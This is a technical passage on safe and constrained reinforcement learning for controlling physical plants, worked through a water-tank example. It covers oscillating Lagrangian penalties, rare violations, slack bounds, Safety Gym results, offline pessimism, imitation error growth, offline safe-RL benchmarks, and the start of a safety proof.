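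Published learning curves can hide this oscillation when they average several training runs. Moskovitz and colleagues trained a simulated walker to move forward while keeping its height below a limit. The average over several runs looked stable, but in a single run the walker switched between walking normally, which broke the limit, and lying on the ground. For example, if two runs alternate between costs of 10 and 40, and one is at 10 whenever the other is at 40, their average is always 25.

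One remedy is to anticipate the other player's move. Moskovitz and colleagues replace the current gradient with twice the current gradient minus the previous one, which bends the path towards the solution. They prove that having only one player do this is not enough in general, so engineers can't just improve the rule that updates the constraint penalty and leave the rest of the learning algorithm unchanged.

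Müller and colleagues damp the oscillation instead. Their price update, in the notation used earlier, is

λ_new = (1 − ατ)λ + α(J_C(π) − d)

with the result kept between zero and a fixed maximum. The factor τ makes the price forget a little of its past in every round. The policy also earns a small bonus for randomness, which discourages sudden changes. In a simulated problem with five states, five actions and five steps per episode, the undamped method went on violating the constraint indefinitely, while the damped one settled down. A different learning rate changed how fast the undamped method oscillated but not how far.

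Müller and colleagues also prove that the strong violation grows no faster than K^0.93 over K episodes, so the share of episodes with a sizeable overrun eventually falls to zero, but very slowly. Ignoring constants, about 5,200 of the first 10,000 episodes could still exceed the budget by a full unit under this bound. They chose the settings for their experiments by trial because the theory's settings would have needed many episodes to show any benefit.

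Later proofs are better but have their own drawbacks. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* reports that another 2024 method lowered the exponent from 0.93 to 6/7. The paper's own algorithm, FlexDOME, keeps the strong violation nearly constant, but its safety margin has to shrink no faster than the error in each episode, because staying below the limit in one episode can't offset exceeding it in an earlier one. This caution reduces reward, and the bound on the lost reward grows as K^(5/6), or about 2,200 units after 10,000 episodes, compared with 100 for a bound that grows as √K.

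These results apply to plants with a short list of states. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (Tran, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) extends the last-iterate guarantee to large problems that a limited set of features can describe, and improves the analysis for small ones. In Müller and colleagues' analysis, the number of episodes needed to bring the latest policy within ε of the best reward and the constraint is proportional to 1/ε¹⁴, compared with 1/ε⁶ in the new one. For ε = 0.1, again ignoring constants, the number falls from 100 trillion episodes to a million. At one episode a day, a million episodes would still take more than 2,700 years.

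Strong damping changes the problem, so the controller settles on a slightly wrong policy. For this reason, *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) makes the damping strength τ proportional to the target error ε. But its proof contains an error term divided by τ, so weaker damping makes the method more sensitive to errors in the estimated rewards and costs.

### Rare violations

An adaptive penalty can respond only to violations that occur in the data. Suppose an episode is one day, the controller updates its policy every 100 days, and the current policy causes an overflow on one day in 10,000. The chance that a batch contains no overflow is 0.9999¹⁰⁰, or about 99 per cent, so the policy looks safe in almost every batch.

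If the penalty weight starts at zero, it stays there until the first overflow, which takes 27 years on average. The estimated rate from the batch containing that overflow is one in 100 days, a hundred times too high. If the budget is one overflow in 20,000 days, that batch raises the weight 199 times as much as a quiet batch lowers it. The weight moves in the right direction on average, but in rare, large jumps followed by decades of slow decline.

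The policy changes before this average emerges. Each of the 100 days shows how much energy a smaller valve opening saves, so learning keeps pushing the water towards the rim. The controller also updates its policy about 100 times over 27 years, so the eventual overflow is evidence only about the policy running on that day. A single overflow also doesn't show which action caused it, which may have been a decision to store water several hours before the storm.

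Engineers can give the learner more regular feedback by penalizing near misses, such as every minute above 9.5 m. However, they have to know which states lead to an overflow, and the stricter limit reduces the usable storage. They can also train the learner on simulated storms, provided someone has thought to include the relevant ones.

### Thin margins

Some budgets are so tight that even the most careful policy barely meets them. The Slater constant ζ measures this as the largest slack any policy can achieve, which is the budget minus the lowest possible expected cost. If the budget is 1 minute of overflow a day and the most careful policy averages 0.9 minutes, ζ is 0.1 minutes.

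A small ζ makes errors in the estimated cost expensive. Suppose the budget is an average of 1 minute. A careful draining schedule averages 0.9 minutes, while a bold one averages exactly 1 minute and saves €10 a day. If the controller knew these averages exactly, it would use the bold schedule every day. If its estimates could be wrong by 0.05 minutes, it has to aim for an average of 0.95 minutes to be sure of staying within the budget. It can then use the bold schedule on only half the days, so it loses an average of €5 a day.

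If the careful schedule averaged 0.5 minutes instead, ζ would be 0.5. The controller could then average 0.95 minutes by using the careful schedule on only one day in ten, and would lose only €1. To keep the loss that small when ζ is 0.1, the error has to fall from 0.05 to 0.01. Cutting the error to a fifth takes 25 times as much data, so the data requirement grows as 1/ζ².

Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, prove that this growth is unavoidable. They assume a simulator from which the learner can request a sample of the next state for any state and action. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the number of samples needed to find a policy within ε of the best reward is

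- |S||A| / ((1 − γ)³ε²) if the policy may exceed the budget by up to ε
- |S||A| / ((1 − γ)⁵ε²ζ²) if it may not exceed the budget at all

Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and γ is the discount factor. If small violations are acceptable, the learner needs about as much data as it would without constraints. If no violations are allowed, it needs more data by a factor equal to the square of the highest possible total cost divided by the slack ζ. A slack of 10 per cent of the highest possible cost therefore requires 100 times as much data, and a slack of 1 per cent requires 10,000 times as much.

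For the second case, Vaswani and colleagues also construct a family of plants on which no algorithm can do better by more than constant and logarithmic factors. The extra difficulty comes from having to know the cost very accurately, not from exploration, since the learner can already sample any state safely.

*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* finds the same pattern when the learner has to move through the plant one step at a time. For the crude tank with 20 levels, five valve settings and 24 hourly decisions, and with ε = 1, its formula gives 1.4 million days if small violations are acceptable. If no violation is acceptable, it gives 800 million days for ζ = 1 and 80 billion for ζ = 0.1. All three figures are for the algorithm's final policy. In the stricter case, that policy stays within the budget, but the policies used during learning may not.

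The inverse square also appears in the data requirement in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025), which covers long-run averages such as yearly emissions. With several constraints, the slack can be smaller than each constraint suggests on its own, because *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025) defines ζ as the largest slack that a single policy can keep in all of them at once. For example, draining early might leave plenty of room in the overflow budget but almost none in the budget for pump wear, while draining late does the reverse.

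These results don't help with a hard limit, where the budget is zero. Costs can't be negative, so even a perfect policy has no slack, which makes ζ zero and the required number of samples infinite. Engineers then need prior knowledge about the plant, such as the range of the valve's gain. If the limit is softer, they can raise the budget or install a larger valve, either of which can increase ζ.

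### Updates that change every state

The algorithms with the strongest proofs store a separate action, or separate action probabilities, for each state, so correcting the policy at 9.2 m does not change what it does at 10 m. A neural network uses the same weights in every state, so a correction in one state can cause an error in another.

This can happen even with two weights. Suppose the tank's policy is u = m + kz, with weights m = 0.39 and k = 0.23, where z is a rescaled water level that runs from −2 at 9 m to 2 at 10 m. At 10 m the policy opens the valve to 0.85, which is safe because the weakest valve in a storm needs an opening of 0.83. At 9.2 m it opens the valve to 0.11 but should open it to 0.17, so a storm could take the water 6 cm over the limit.

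A standard gradient update corrects this error by changing each weight in proportion to its effect on the output at 9.2 m, which gives m = 0.41 and k = 0.20. The policy is now correct at 9.2 m, but at 10 m it opens the valve to only 0.82. A storm that arrives when the tank is at 10 m would now cause an overflow of about 2 cm, which would not have happened before the update.

More training can fix this, because a straight line can satisfy the tank's limit at every level, though the controller has to encounter the new error first, perhaps through another overflow. The trust region in constrained policy optimisation (CPO) makes such damage less likely by keeping each update small. But it limits the average change over the states the controller visits, so the policy can still change a lot in a rarely visited state.

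A proof for a policy with shared weights must bound this side effect everywhere. Tran and colleagues assume that their policy can reproduce the ideal update to within a fixed error for every state and action. Engineers can check this condition for a small set of features, but can hardly do so for a large neural network. The accompanying experiment uses an artificial problem built to have the structure the proof requires.

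### Safety Gym and later tests

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated robot tasks, gave researchers a common way to compare learning algorithms under constraints. OpenAI hoped for algorithms that would be safe even while learning, so that a car, for example, could learn to avoid accidents without having any.

The suite has three robots: a point that turns and moves, a wheeled car and a four-legged robot called Doggo. Each has to reach a goal, press the right button or push a box to a target while avoiding dangerous areas, fragile vases, pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects. By default, each unsafe step has a cost of 1. The layout changes at random in every episode, so a robot can't memorise a safe route. The suite includes 18 tasks with constraints and nine without them for testing ordinary learning.

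Safety Gym lets users choose the cost budget. Ray and colleagues capped the expected total cost of an episode, with a single budget covering all kinds of unsafe contact. They measured the final policy's reward and constraint violation, and the average cost per step throughout training. The table gives their results over all 18 tasks, with three training runs for each. PPO and TRPO are standard algorithms that ignore the cost, and each figure is relative to PPO.

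| Algorithm | Reward | Final violation | Cost rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| PPO with a Lagrangian price | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO with a Lagrangian price | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The Lagrangian methods removed 97 to 98 per cent of the final violation but gave up at least two-thirds of the reward. CPO kept most of the reward but removed less than half of the violation. Ray and colleagues rank any policy that breaks the constraint below every policy that meets it, so by their standard the Lagrangian methods did better. This reversed the result of the original CPO experiments, and it is more convincing because Achiam, one of those colleagues, had led the work on CPO.

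The cost rate doesn't show how steady the cost was during training. Ray and colleagues concede that a run with large swings in cost can have the same rate as a run with a constant cost. For example, a controller whose cost alternates between 10 and 40 units would have the same rate as one whose cost is always 25.

Safety Gym is also a poor test of rare or irreversible failures. Its harder tasks are crowded with obstacles, so violations are common and the learner gets plenty of feedback. Each episode starts with a fresh layout, so a broken vase has no lasting effect. The results are good evidence that neural networks have trouble keeping violations within a budget even under these fairly forgiving conditions, but we can infer little from them about a power plant that might fail once in 30 years.

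Later suites kept much of this design. *GUARD* (2023), which builds on Safety Gym, is designed to let researchers add new algorithms and tasks and compare them under the same conditions.

Cao and colleagues argue that methods with soft constraints assume the controller will learn to be safe by experiencing violations, which a safety-critical plant may not be able to tolerate. Experiments from 2026 suggest that prior knowledge helps more than a stricter budget. CAPSULE, which learned its model from logs beforehand, had fewer violations than three methods with budgets of zero, and AutoSafe, which relies on a certified controller, had none in simulation. Both results come from small sets of simulations run by the methods' designers, so they don't settle how well either approach would work on a large plant.

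### What a safe baseline or a filter removes

Engineers can avoid some of these difficulties by giving the controller a safe baseline or putting a verified filter in front of the plant.

| Difficulty | With a safe baseline | With a verified filter |
|---|---|---|
| Unvisited states | Safe start, but slow exploration without further assumptions | No violations, but possibly lost performance |
| Irreversible mistakes | Remains if the baseline can't recover from the new state | Removed |
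| Lagging price | Removed if each policy must pass a pessimistic cost test | Removed for the limit that the filter enforces |
| Rare violations | Remains for new policies whose safety is judged from data | Removed if the filter's bounds cover the rare event |
| Thin margins | Remains | Remains as lost performance |
| Shared weights | Remains | No longer a danger, but can still reduce reward |

A baseline helps only if it can still keep the plant safe from its current state. If the controller has already let the weaker tank reach 9.8 m in a storm, returning to the baseline won't prevent an overflow. Using the baseline also reduces reward. Zuo and Stradi bound this loss by the length of an episode times the probability of using the baseline, summed over all episodes. For an hourly controller that uses its baseline half the time for 1,000 days, the bound is 12,000 units of reward.

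A filter would prevent the overflow by acting earlier. If the engineers can't rule out a gain of 0.8 above 9.5 m, the filter has to keep the water at or below 9.5 m, which requires

u ≥ (x − 8.5)/1.2

Both tanks are then safe, even in a storm unlike any they have been exposed to. But the filter doesn't identify which tank is stronger, so the owner of the stronger one still loses half a metre of storage. To recover that storage, the engineers would have to inspect the vent or test the valve under controlled conditions.

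A filter also leaves the learner to handle the other budgets. For example, the filter can keep the water below the rim while a Lagrange multiplier controls pump wear. The multiplier will still adjust late, but this is usually acceptable when wear is slow.

Knowledge missing from the data has to come from another source. For example, Cao and colleagues' method needs a safe controller that already specifies an action for every state, and engineers have to design that controller without trial and error on the plant.

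## How much a fixed data set can support

Offline reinforcement learning never acts on the plant during training, so it can't test its predictions there. The quality of the policy depends on how well the data set covers the states the policy will reach and the actions it will take.

### Guessed values for untried actions

Many offline methods build on Q-learning, which estimates the value Q(s, a) of taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. For each logged transition from s to s′ with reward r, it moves Q(s, a) towards

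r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where the maximum is over every action a′ available in s′. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* describes what goes wrong with logged data. The formula uses the values of actions that nobody took, and the maximum tends to select whichever of them the network has overestimated most.

Suppose the tank's operators always opened the valve to at least 0.6 when the water was above 9.5 m. The reward is −u, where u is the valve opening, with a penalty of 100 for an overflow, but the log contains no overflows. Logged openings of 0.8 and 0.6 have rewards of −0.8 and −0.6, so the network may well predict a reward of −0.3 for an opening of 0.3. Q-learning then ranks 0.3 above the logged openings. At 9.8 m, with a storm and a weak valve, an opening of 0.3 would take the water to 10.44 m.

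The error also spreads to lower water levels, because Q-learning uses the invented value at 9.8 m to calculate their values. The policy then learns that high water carries little penalty and lets the tank fill. An online learner would discover the mistake in the first storm, but an offline learner never would, even with ten more years of records from the same operators.

An action that appears only a few times causes similar trouble. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, explain this with a single-decision problem. Suppose the log covers five draining schedules. The operators tried four of them 100 times each and the fifth only once. Daily results vary with a standard deviation of 1, and the fifth schedule is on average 0.5 worse than the others. A learner that picks the schedule with the highest logged average will choose the bad one 27 per cent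 of the time, because one lucky day is enough to give it the highest average.

### Pessimism

The usual remedy is to lower the estimated value of actions that have little data in the log. Jin and colleagues do this with pessimistic value iteration, which starts at the last step of an episode and works backwards. At each step h, it estimates the value of every action in every state, subtracts a margin Γ_h(s, a) at least as large as the likely error, and picks the action with the highest remaining value. In the example, a margin of two standard errors subtracts 2 from the estimate for the schedule with one trial and 0.2 from the estimates for the others. The learner then chooses the bad schedule less than 1 per cent of the time.

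The margin subtracts the uncertainty term that online exploration adds as a bonus. An online learner can try actions with uncertain outcomes because it will observe the results.

If the margins cover all the estimation errors with probability at least 1 − δ, then with that probability the learned policy π̂ satisfies

V*(s) − V^π̂(s) ≤ 2 Σ_h E_π*[ Γ_h(s_h, a_h) ]

Here V* is the expected total reward of the best policy π*, V^π̂ is that of the learned policy, and the sum runs over the H steps of an episode. The learned policy's expected total reward falls short of the best policy's by at most twice the total margin along the path the best policy would take. Having little data on bad actions does no harm, and the best policy need not be known in advance.

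In a day of 24 hourly decisions with rewards between 0 and 1, if the margin is 0.1 at every step along the best policy's path, the loss is at most 4.8 out of 24. If the best policy needs an action in the twelfth hour that is missing from the data, the margin there has to cover the 13 units of reward still available. The bound then rises to about 31, which exceeds the day's maximum reward of 24 and so rules out nothing.

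The general bound assumes little more than that the log came from the plant in question and that the plant has not changed since. It holds however the earlier controller chose its actions. If the plant is linear in a known set of features and the log covers the best policy well, the loss shrinks as 1/√K, where K is the number of logged episodes. Jin and colleagues also prove that no offline algorithm can do much better on such plants, apart from factors that depend on the number of features and the episode length.

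In the tank example, a pessimistic learner keeps the valve at 0.6 or more when the level is above 9.5 m, as the operators did. At 9.6 m, an opening of 0.5 would be enough even in a storm, but the log contains no evidence of this, so the owner keeps paying for the extra opening.

### Conservative and implicit Q-learning

Engineers can rarely calculate a trustworthy margin for a large neural network. Conservative Q-learning gets a similar effect by adding a term to the training loss. The term lowers the values of actions the current policy is likely to take and raises the values of actions in the log. The estimate for 0.3 at 9.8 m then falls below the estimate for 0.6. Engineers have to choose the term's weight. If it is too small, the invented values remain, and if it is too large, the policy does little more than copy the operators.

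Implicit Q-learning never evaluates an unlogged action. It trains a second network, V(s), to estimate the value of a state when the controller takes one of the better actions logged there. The training loss weights the squared error by τ when Q(s, a) is above V(s) and by 1 − τ when it is below. If half the logged actions in a state are worth −10 and half are worth −20, then τ = 0.5 gives the average, −15, while τ = 0.9 gives −11. The update for Q(s, a) uses r + γV(s′), so it doesn't need a maximum over guessed action values.

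The policy then copies the logged actions, weighting each by e^(β(Q − V)). With β = 0.2, an action with Q = −10 gets 7.4 times the weight of one with Q = −20 in the same state.

*Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* tests this method on a simulated polymerisation reactor, which gives off heat and can run out of control if it gets too hot. Conventional feedback controllers with randomly chosen settings generated the log by running the reactor 100 times in each of three scenarios. In the table, a score of 0 corresponds to the worst logged run and 100 to the best.

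| Controller | Startup | Grade change down | Grade change up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logged controllers, average | 39.4 | 52.6 | 41.4 |
| Copy of the logged actions | 41.2 | 72.6 | 4.7 |
| Copy with correction | 66.2 | 80.8 | 66.9 |
| Implicit Q-learning | 98.6 | 89.0 | 88.4 |
| Implicit Q-learning with correction | 96.7 | 90.4 | 88.9 |

The correction is a separate network that predicts a cost from the state and the action. Its structure makes the predicted cost convex in the action, so it has no false minima. At each step, the controller adjusts the policy's action slightly to lower the predicted cost. An ordinary network predicted the cost more accurately but gave less reliable directions for this adjustment. For implicit Q-learning, the correction hardly changed the averages but raised the worst startup run from 72.7 to 81.1.

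However, the correction is a weak safety measure. The cost function measures distance from the target temperature and concentration, so the network steers towards the target but doesn't enforce any limit. The network also learned from the same log as the policy. The stronger result is that implicit Q-learning, trained only on the records of mediocre controllers, nearly matched the best of them.

Kumar, Kostrikov and Levine (2022) explain in *Should I use offline RL or imitation learning?* that offline reinforcement learning can stitch together good parts of different runs. If the day operator fills the tank efficiently and the night operator drains it efficiently, the log may contain no day that is good from start to finish, but a learner that values each state separately can combine the efficient filling and draining. Copying only the best whole days would miss this combination. Offline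 reinforcement learning did far better than imitation on maze tasks that need stitching, but the two were about equal on walking and running tasks, whose logs contain some good complete runs. With near-expert data, no algorithm can improve on plain copying in the worst case.

### Coverage as a number

Theorists measure coverage by dividing how often the new policy would visit a state and take a certain action there by how often this happens in the log. If the new policy visits a state as often as the operators did, but always chooses an action they chose on 1 per cent of their visits, the ratio is 100. If they never chose it, the ratio is infinite. Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, note that earlier proofs usually assume a limit on the largest such ratio, the concentrability coefficient.

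The new policy may also visit the state more often, and the state and action ratios multiply. Suppose the tank spent 0.1 per cent of its time near 9.8 m, and a policy that stores more water would keep it there 20 per cent of the time. The state ratio is then 200, and multiplying it by an action ratio of 100 gives 20,000. A year's log covers 525,600 minutes, of which about 526 are near 9.8 m, and only about five of those contain the action the new policy would always take there.

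The number of samples the learner needs also depends on how much the results vary. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) reviews a pessimistic algorithm whose error bound multiplies a coverage term by the standard deviation of what follows the action. Five samples may be enough for a pump that always behaves the same way, but they are of little use for a tank whose inflow depends on the weather, because all five may come from one dry afternoon.

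A conventional feedback controller produces data with particularly poor coverage because it always responds to the same conditions in the same way. Operators can improve the coverage by varying the valve setting slightly within a range they already know to be safe, but this is a small online experiment, and the data still include nothing outside that range.

### How copying errors grow

Copying a trusted controller avoids invented values, but small errors can carry the plant away from the states in the log. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a bound on the damage that grows with the square of the run's length. *MPC-Inspired Neural Network Policies for Sequential Decision Making* (2018) writes it as

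J(copy) ≤ J(teacher) + T²ε

where J is the expected total cost, T is the number of steps and ε is the copy's average error in states that the teacher visits. Suppose each step costs at most 1 and ε is the probability of a wrong action. The copy has T chances to make its first mistake, each with probability ε, and after it the copy may be lost for up to T more steps. With one decision a minute and a mistake in one minute out of 10,000, the bound for a day is 207 bad minutes. If the copy recovered at once from every mistake, it would average 0.14.

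The number of mistakes grows only in proportion to T, rather than T², if the teacher can correct the copy's own mistakes. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) describes an algorithm for this called DAgger. The copy runs the plant, the teacher labels the states it reached with the right actions, and the copy trains again on all the data so far. On a real plant, this means letting a partly trained copy take control. Engineers can avoid that if they have a good simulator and a teacher that is itself a program.

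The quadratic bound suits discrete choices, such as which of two pumps to start. A valve opening is continuous, and a copy that outputs 0.512 when the teacher outputs 0.510 is wrong by this count. Almost every action is then a mistake, and the bound is useless. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, measured the size of the error instead and found something worse than a square. They constructed problems in which the error on the teacher's states can be as small as ε, up to a constant, but the expected error when the copy runs the plant is at least proportional to

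min( 1.05^H ε, 1/(ML²) )

Here H is the number of steps, and L and M limit how steep the policy can be and how sharply it can bend. The factor 1.05^H is about 130 after 100 steps and 17,000 after 200, though the other term caps this growth. At one decision a minute, 200 steps take a little over three hours.

Imitating the teacher can destabilise these plants even though their dynamics are smooth, disturbances die out exponentially fast whether or not the teacher is in control, and the teacher is smooth and deterministic. This can happen because the learner doesn't know the dynamics. In the proof there are two possible plants, each with its own teacher, and the learner has too little data to determine which pair it has. Each teacher stabilises its own plant but would destabilise the other, so a learner that imitates closely enough to match the data will make one of the two unstable.

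The result also covers offline reinforcement learning, even if the learner knows the reward. It applies to any method that produces a smooth policy whose randomness, if any, is the same in every state. Policies outside this class can avoid this limit on these problems. In simulations, a policy trained by standard imitation drifted badly. A diffusion policy, which generates its actions step by step from random noise, did better, and it improved further when it committed to four or eight actions at a time. But over long runs, doing nothing beat all the learned policies because the plant was stable on its own.

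Engineers who know the dynamics can also restrict the search to policies that keep the plant stable, which is why a predictive controller with a known model and a built-in error tolerance makes a good teacher. Plain copying also works if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the teacher's usual path. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that no algorithm avoids exponential growth in error in the worst case when the plant may be unstable, the model is unknown, and the learner has only ordinary demonstrations.

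### Problems where a fixed log needs exponentially many samples

Even without copying, a learner may need an impossible amount of logged data. Wang and colleagues study a basic task, which is to estimate the total reward of a given policy from a log. They assume that the value of every policy is a weighted sum of d known features, and that the log covers all the features as evenly as possible. In ordinary prediction problems this would be ideal. Yet they prove that with H steps, some plants require on the order of

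(d/2)^H

samples. For ten features and 24 hourly decisions that is 6 × 10¹⁶, ignoring constants.

Covering the features is a weaker condition than covering the states. The learner fits values for the last step, uses them to fit the step before, and so on back to the start. At each step, it has to extrapolate to states that the log doesn't contain, which can multiply the error. If the error only doubled at each step, 24 steps would multiply it by about 17 million.

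The bound does not apply if the log has enough samples of every state and action, if it came from a controller close enough to the new policy, or if the features satisfy stronger conditions.

Zanette (2020), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, removes sampling error by letting the learner see the exact reward and transition probabilities at every point in the data set. A helper who knows all the possible plants also picks the best points in advance. With d features, the learner may still need about (1/(1 − γ))^d points when the process has no fixed end and future rewards are discounted by γ. With γ = 0.99 and ten features, that is 10²⁰ points.

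The cause is that a reward tells the learner only about the difference between two values. Suppose the value of a state is θ times its feature, with θ unknown. A state with feature 0.99 leads to a state with feature 1, and γ is 0.99. The values have to satisfy

0.99θ = r + 0.99θ

so r is 0 whatever θ is, and the learner gains nothing from observing it. In Zanette's hardest examples, the informative points lie in a tiny region of the feature space whose position differs from plant to plant. No list of points drawn up in advance will cover every possible position.

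Online learning easily avoids the difficulty in some of these examples, because the learner can use each result to choose what to try next. This is the clearest theoretical argument for acting on the plant while learning. It only partly solves the problem for safety-critical control, because the informative state may be a dangerous one, such as a nearly full tank in a storm.

Both results are about worst cases, so they don't imply that a typical plant is this hard. They do show that a large, varied log and a good set of features are not always enough.

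### Bounding a new policy before it runs

A system's owner may not need the best policy, only some assurance that the new one won't be worse than the old one. Simão studies this as safe policy improvement, where the algorithm must return a policy that, with high probability, is no worse than the one that produced the data by more than a small allowed loss.

One family of these algorithms keeps the old policy where there is little data. Engineers set a minimum count, say 100. If the log contains a valve opening at a given level fewer than 100 times, the new policy must use that opening at that level as often as the operators did. Elsewhere it can improve on their choices. For the tank, the new policy keeps the operators' habits above 9.5 m and can save energy at lower levels, where the operators tried many settings.

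Simão reduces the data needed by using the structure of the plant. Two tanks with 100 levels each have 10,000 joint states, but if neither tank affects the other, the learner has to estimate only 200 individual tank states. In his experiments, algorithms that used such structure needed orders of magnitude less data. He also extends the guarantee to cases where nobody wrote down the old policy, as with human operators, and the learner has to estimate it from the log.

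High-confidence off-policy evaluation uses logged data to calculate a lower bound on the performance of a new policy, whatever its source. Engineers release the policy only if that bound is high enough. The simplest method is importance sampling, which weights each logged episode by how much more likely it would be under the new policy than under the policy that generated the data.

Suppose the old controller drained the tank late on a random tenth of days, and the new policy would always drain late. Late days get a weight of 10 and the others a weight of 0, so 1,000 logged days include 100 useful ones. If those 100 days have an average score of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, then by Hoeffding's inequality the new policy's true average is at least 0.68, with 95 per cent confidence. If the old controller averages 0.6, the new policy passes because its lower bound is above that average.

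Estimating a new policy's performance from the logged days that match its choices becomes impractical when each day involves many decisions. If the old controller made each of 24 hourly choices by tossing a coin, only about one day in 17 million would match the new policy throughout. Wang and colleagues note that the variance of importance sampling grows exponentially with the number of steps when the two policies differ a lot. If the old controller never varied its actions, the log may contain no matching days.

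The probability of a rare failure is even harder to estimate. If none of the 100 late days had an overflow, the engineers can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that the chance of an overflow is below 3 per cent a day. Engineers can therefore show from a log that a policy saves energy long before they can show that it is safe. Safe policy improvement can also fail to establish safety if its reward mostly reflects energy use.

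### Offline learning within a cost budget

Offline learners can also train under a cost budget if the log records costs as well as rewards. Researchers usually compare such methods on DSRL, a benchmark of fixed data sets from simulated robots and cars. The benchmark reports each policy's cost divided by the budget, so a value of 1 or less meets the constraint.

The obvious approach is to combine offline learning with a Lagrangian price on cost, but offline there is no new measurement of the policy's cost from which to adjust the price. Estimating the cost from the log at every round is unstable, according to Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2025), in *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, O3SRL, avoids this step. It keeps a short list of possible prices, five in the main experiments, and repeats a cycle:

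1. It picks a price λ at random, according to current probabilities.
2. It replaces each logged reward with r − λ(c − (1 − γ)d), where c is the logged cost and d is the budget.
3. It gives an ordinary offline algorithm ten small updates on these rewards.
4. It shifts the probabilities towards prices at which the policy scores badly, which favours high prices when the policy costs too much.

The word "online" in the paper's title refers to the rule for choosing prices. The learner never touches the plant.

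Chemingui and colleagues tested nine methods on eight robot tasks with a cost budget of 5. O3SRL was the only one whose average cost met the budget on all eight. CAPS and FISOR, two recent methods, met it on six. Another method copied only logged episodes that had stayed within the budget, but its average cost still exceeded the budget on seven of the eight tasks, so safe examples were not enough to make a safe policy.

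O3SRL's averages also obscure at least one failure. On a simulated drone task, its cost over three training runs had a mean of 0.68 and a standard deviation of 1.18. Since costs can't be negative, two of the runs must have had costs near zero, and the third must have had a cost of about twice the budget. An operator would install the policy from only one run, which could be the one that exceeded the budget.

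In *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wang and Zhang (2026) aim for zero violations instead of a budget. Their method, MoViL, works backwards through the log to learn which states are safe in the long run. It starts with all states that don't break the limit, keeps only those from which enough logged actions lead to another state in the set, and repeats this until the set stops shrinking. In the tank, the first round would remove levels from which the logged actions usually led to an overflow a minute later, and each later round would extend this by another minute.

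At run time, a second network checks each action the policy proposes. If the estimated chance of staying in the set is below 0.99, the controller compares ten candidate actions and takes the one with the lowest predicted cost. The ten candidates may all be unsafe, so this check does not guarantee a safe action, even though it resembles a safety filter.

MoViL stayed within a cost budget of 10 on all 17 DSRL tasks in the comparison. Its normalised cost averaged 0.04 on the robot tasks and 0.03 on the driving tasks. GSCO, a rival method, also stayed within the budget on every task, but its average rewards were lower. On a small steering problem with a known answer, MoViL's safe set overlapped the true one by 99.3 per cent. MoViL misclassified 0.42 per cent of the unsafe states as safe. The more cautious FISOR misclassified none of them, but it classified 5.5 per cent of the safe states as unsafe.

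Wang and Zhang prove that the method recovers a safe set if the present state and action fully determine the next state, the networks' errors are small, and in every state of the set at least a minimum share of the logged actions keep the plant inside it. A tank with random inflow does not meet the first condition.

All these scores come from running the finished policy in the simulator. The comparison is fair, but a plant owner who has only logged data could not repeat it before deploying the policy.

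### Logs with few failures

The log for MoViL's steering problem contained 200,000 transitions. Wang and Zhang deliberately started some of the runs close to the obstacle and often steered as hard as possible, so the data had many examples on both sides of the safety boundary. Operators of a well-run plant stay away from the limit, so their log has few examples near it, and any failures may come from equipment that the owner has since replaced.

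The labels near the edge are therefore unreliable as well as scarce. Suppose the tank's operators sometimes used an opening of 0.6 at 9.8 m, always in dry weather, and the tank never overflowed. Each of those minutes counts as a safe example. But in a storm with a weak valve, the same action would take the water to 10.08 m. Pessimism doesn't correct for this, because the action is in the log and its recorded results are good.

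More careful statistics would catch it, but they would require much more data. Engineers could use the log to build a shield that calculates the highest chance of an overflow consistent with the data for each level and opening, and blocks the action if that chance is too high. After 300 minutes without an overflow, and treating the minutes as independent, they could be 95 per cent confident that the chance is below 1 per cent a minute. To be equally confident that it is below one in a million, they would need about 3 million minutes without an overflow, or nearly six years with the water at 9.8 m. Minutes in the same dry spell are not independent, so the real requirement is higher.

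Kumar and colleagues suggest adding bad examples to the data. In their tests on seven Atari games, offline reinforcement learning on slightly noisy expert data did better than plain copying on the same amount of data, because it learned from the mistakes what to avoid. For a plant, the bad examples would have to come from a simulator, which must then be accurate in situations where it can't be checked against the log.

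Physical knowledge is often easier to obtain than more data. The tank's safety filter requires an opening of at least 0.67 at 9.8 m, and engineers can derive that rule even if the log contains no storms.

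## What can be proved before a controller is switched on

The proof that the tank's frozen rule is safe takes only a few lines, and each step depends on an assumption that engineers can name and check.

### A complete proof for the tank

The frozen controller keeps the valve shut when the water level x is at or below 9 m, and sets the valve opening to u = (x − 9)/1.2 above that. The claim is that if the water starts at or below 10 m, it will be at or below 10 m at the end of every later minute, for every inflow q from 0 to 1 and every valve gain b from 1.2 to 2.0.

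1. Suppose x is at most 9. The valve is shut, so x′ = x + q. The inflow is at most 1, so x′ is at most 10.
2. Suppose x is between 9 and 10. The rule asks for an opening between 0 and 0.83, which the valve can deliver. Because b is at least 1.2, the valve removes b·u ≥ 1.2 · (x − 9)/1.2 = x − 9. The new level is therefore at most x + 1 − (x − 9) = 10.
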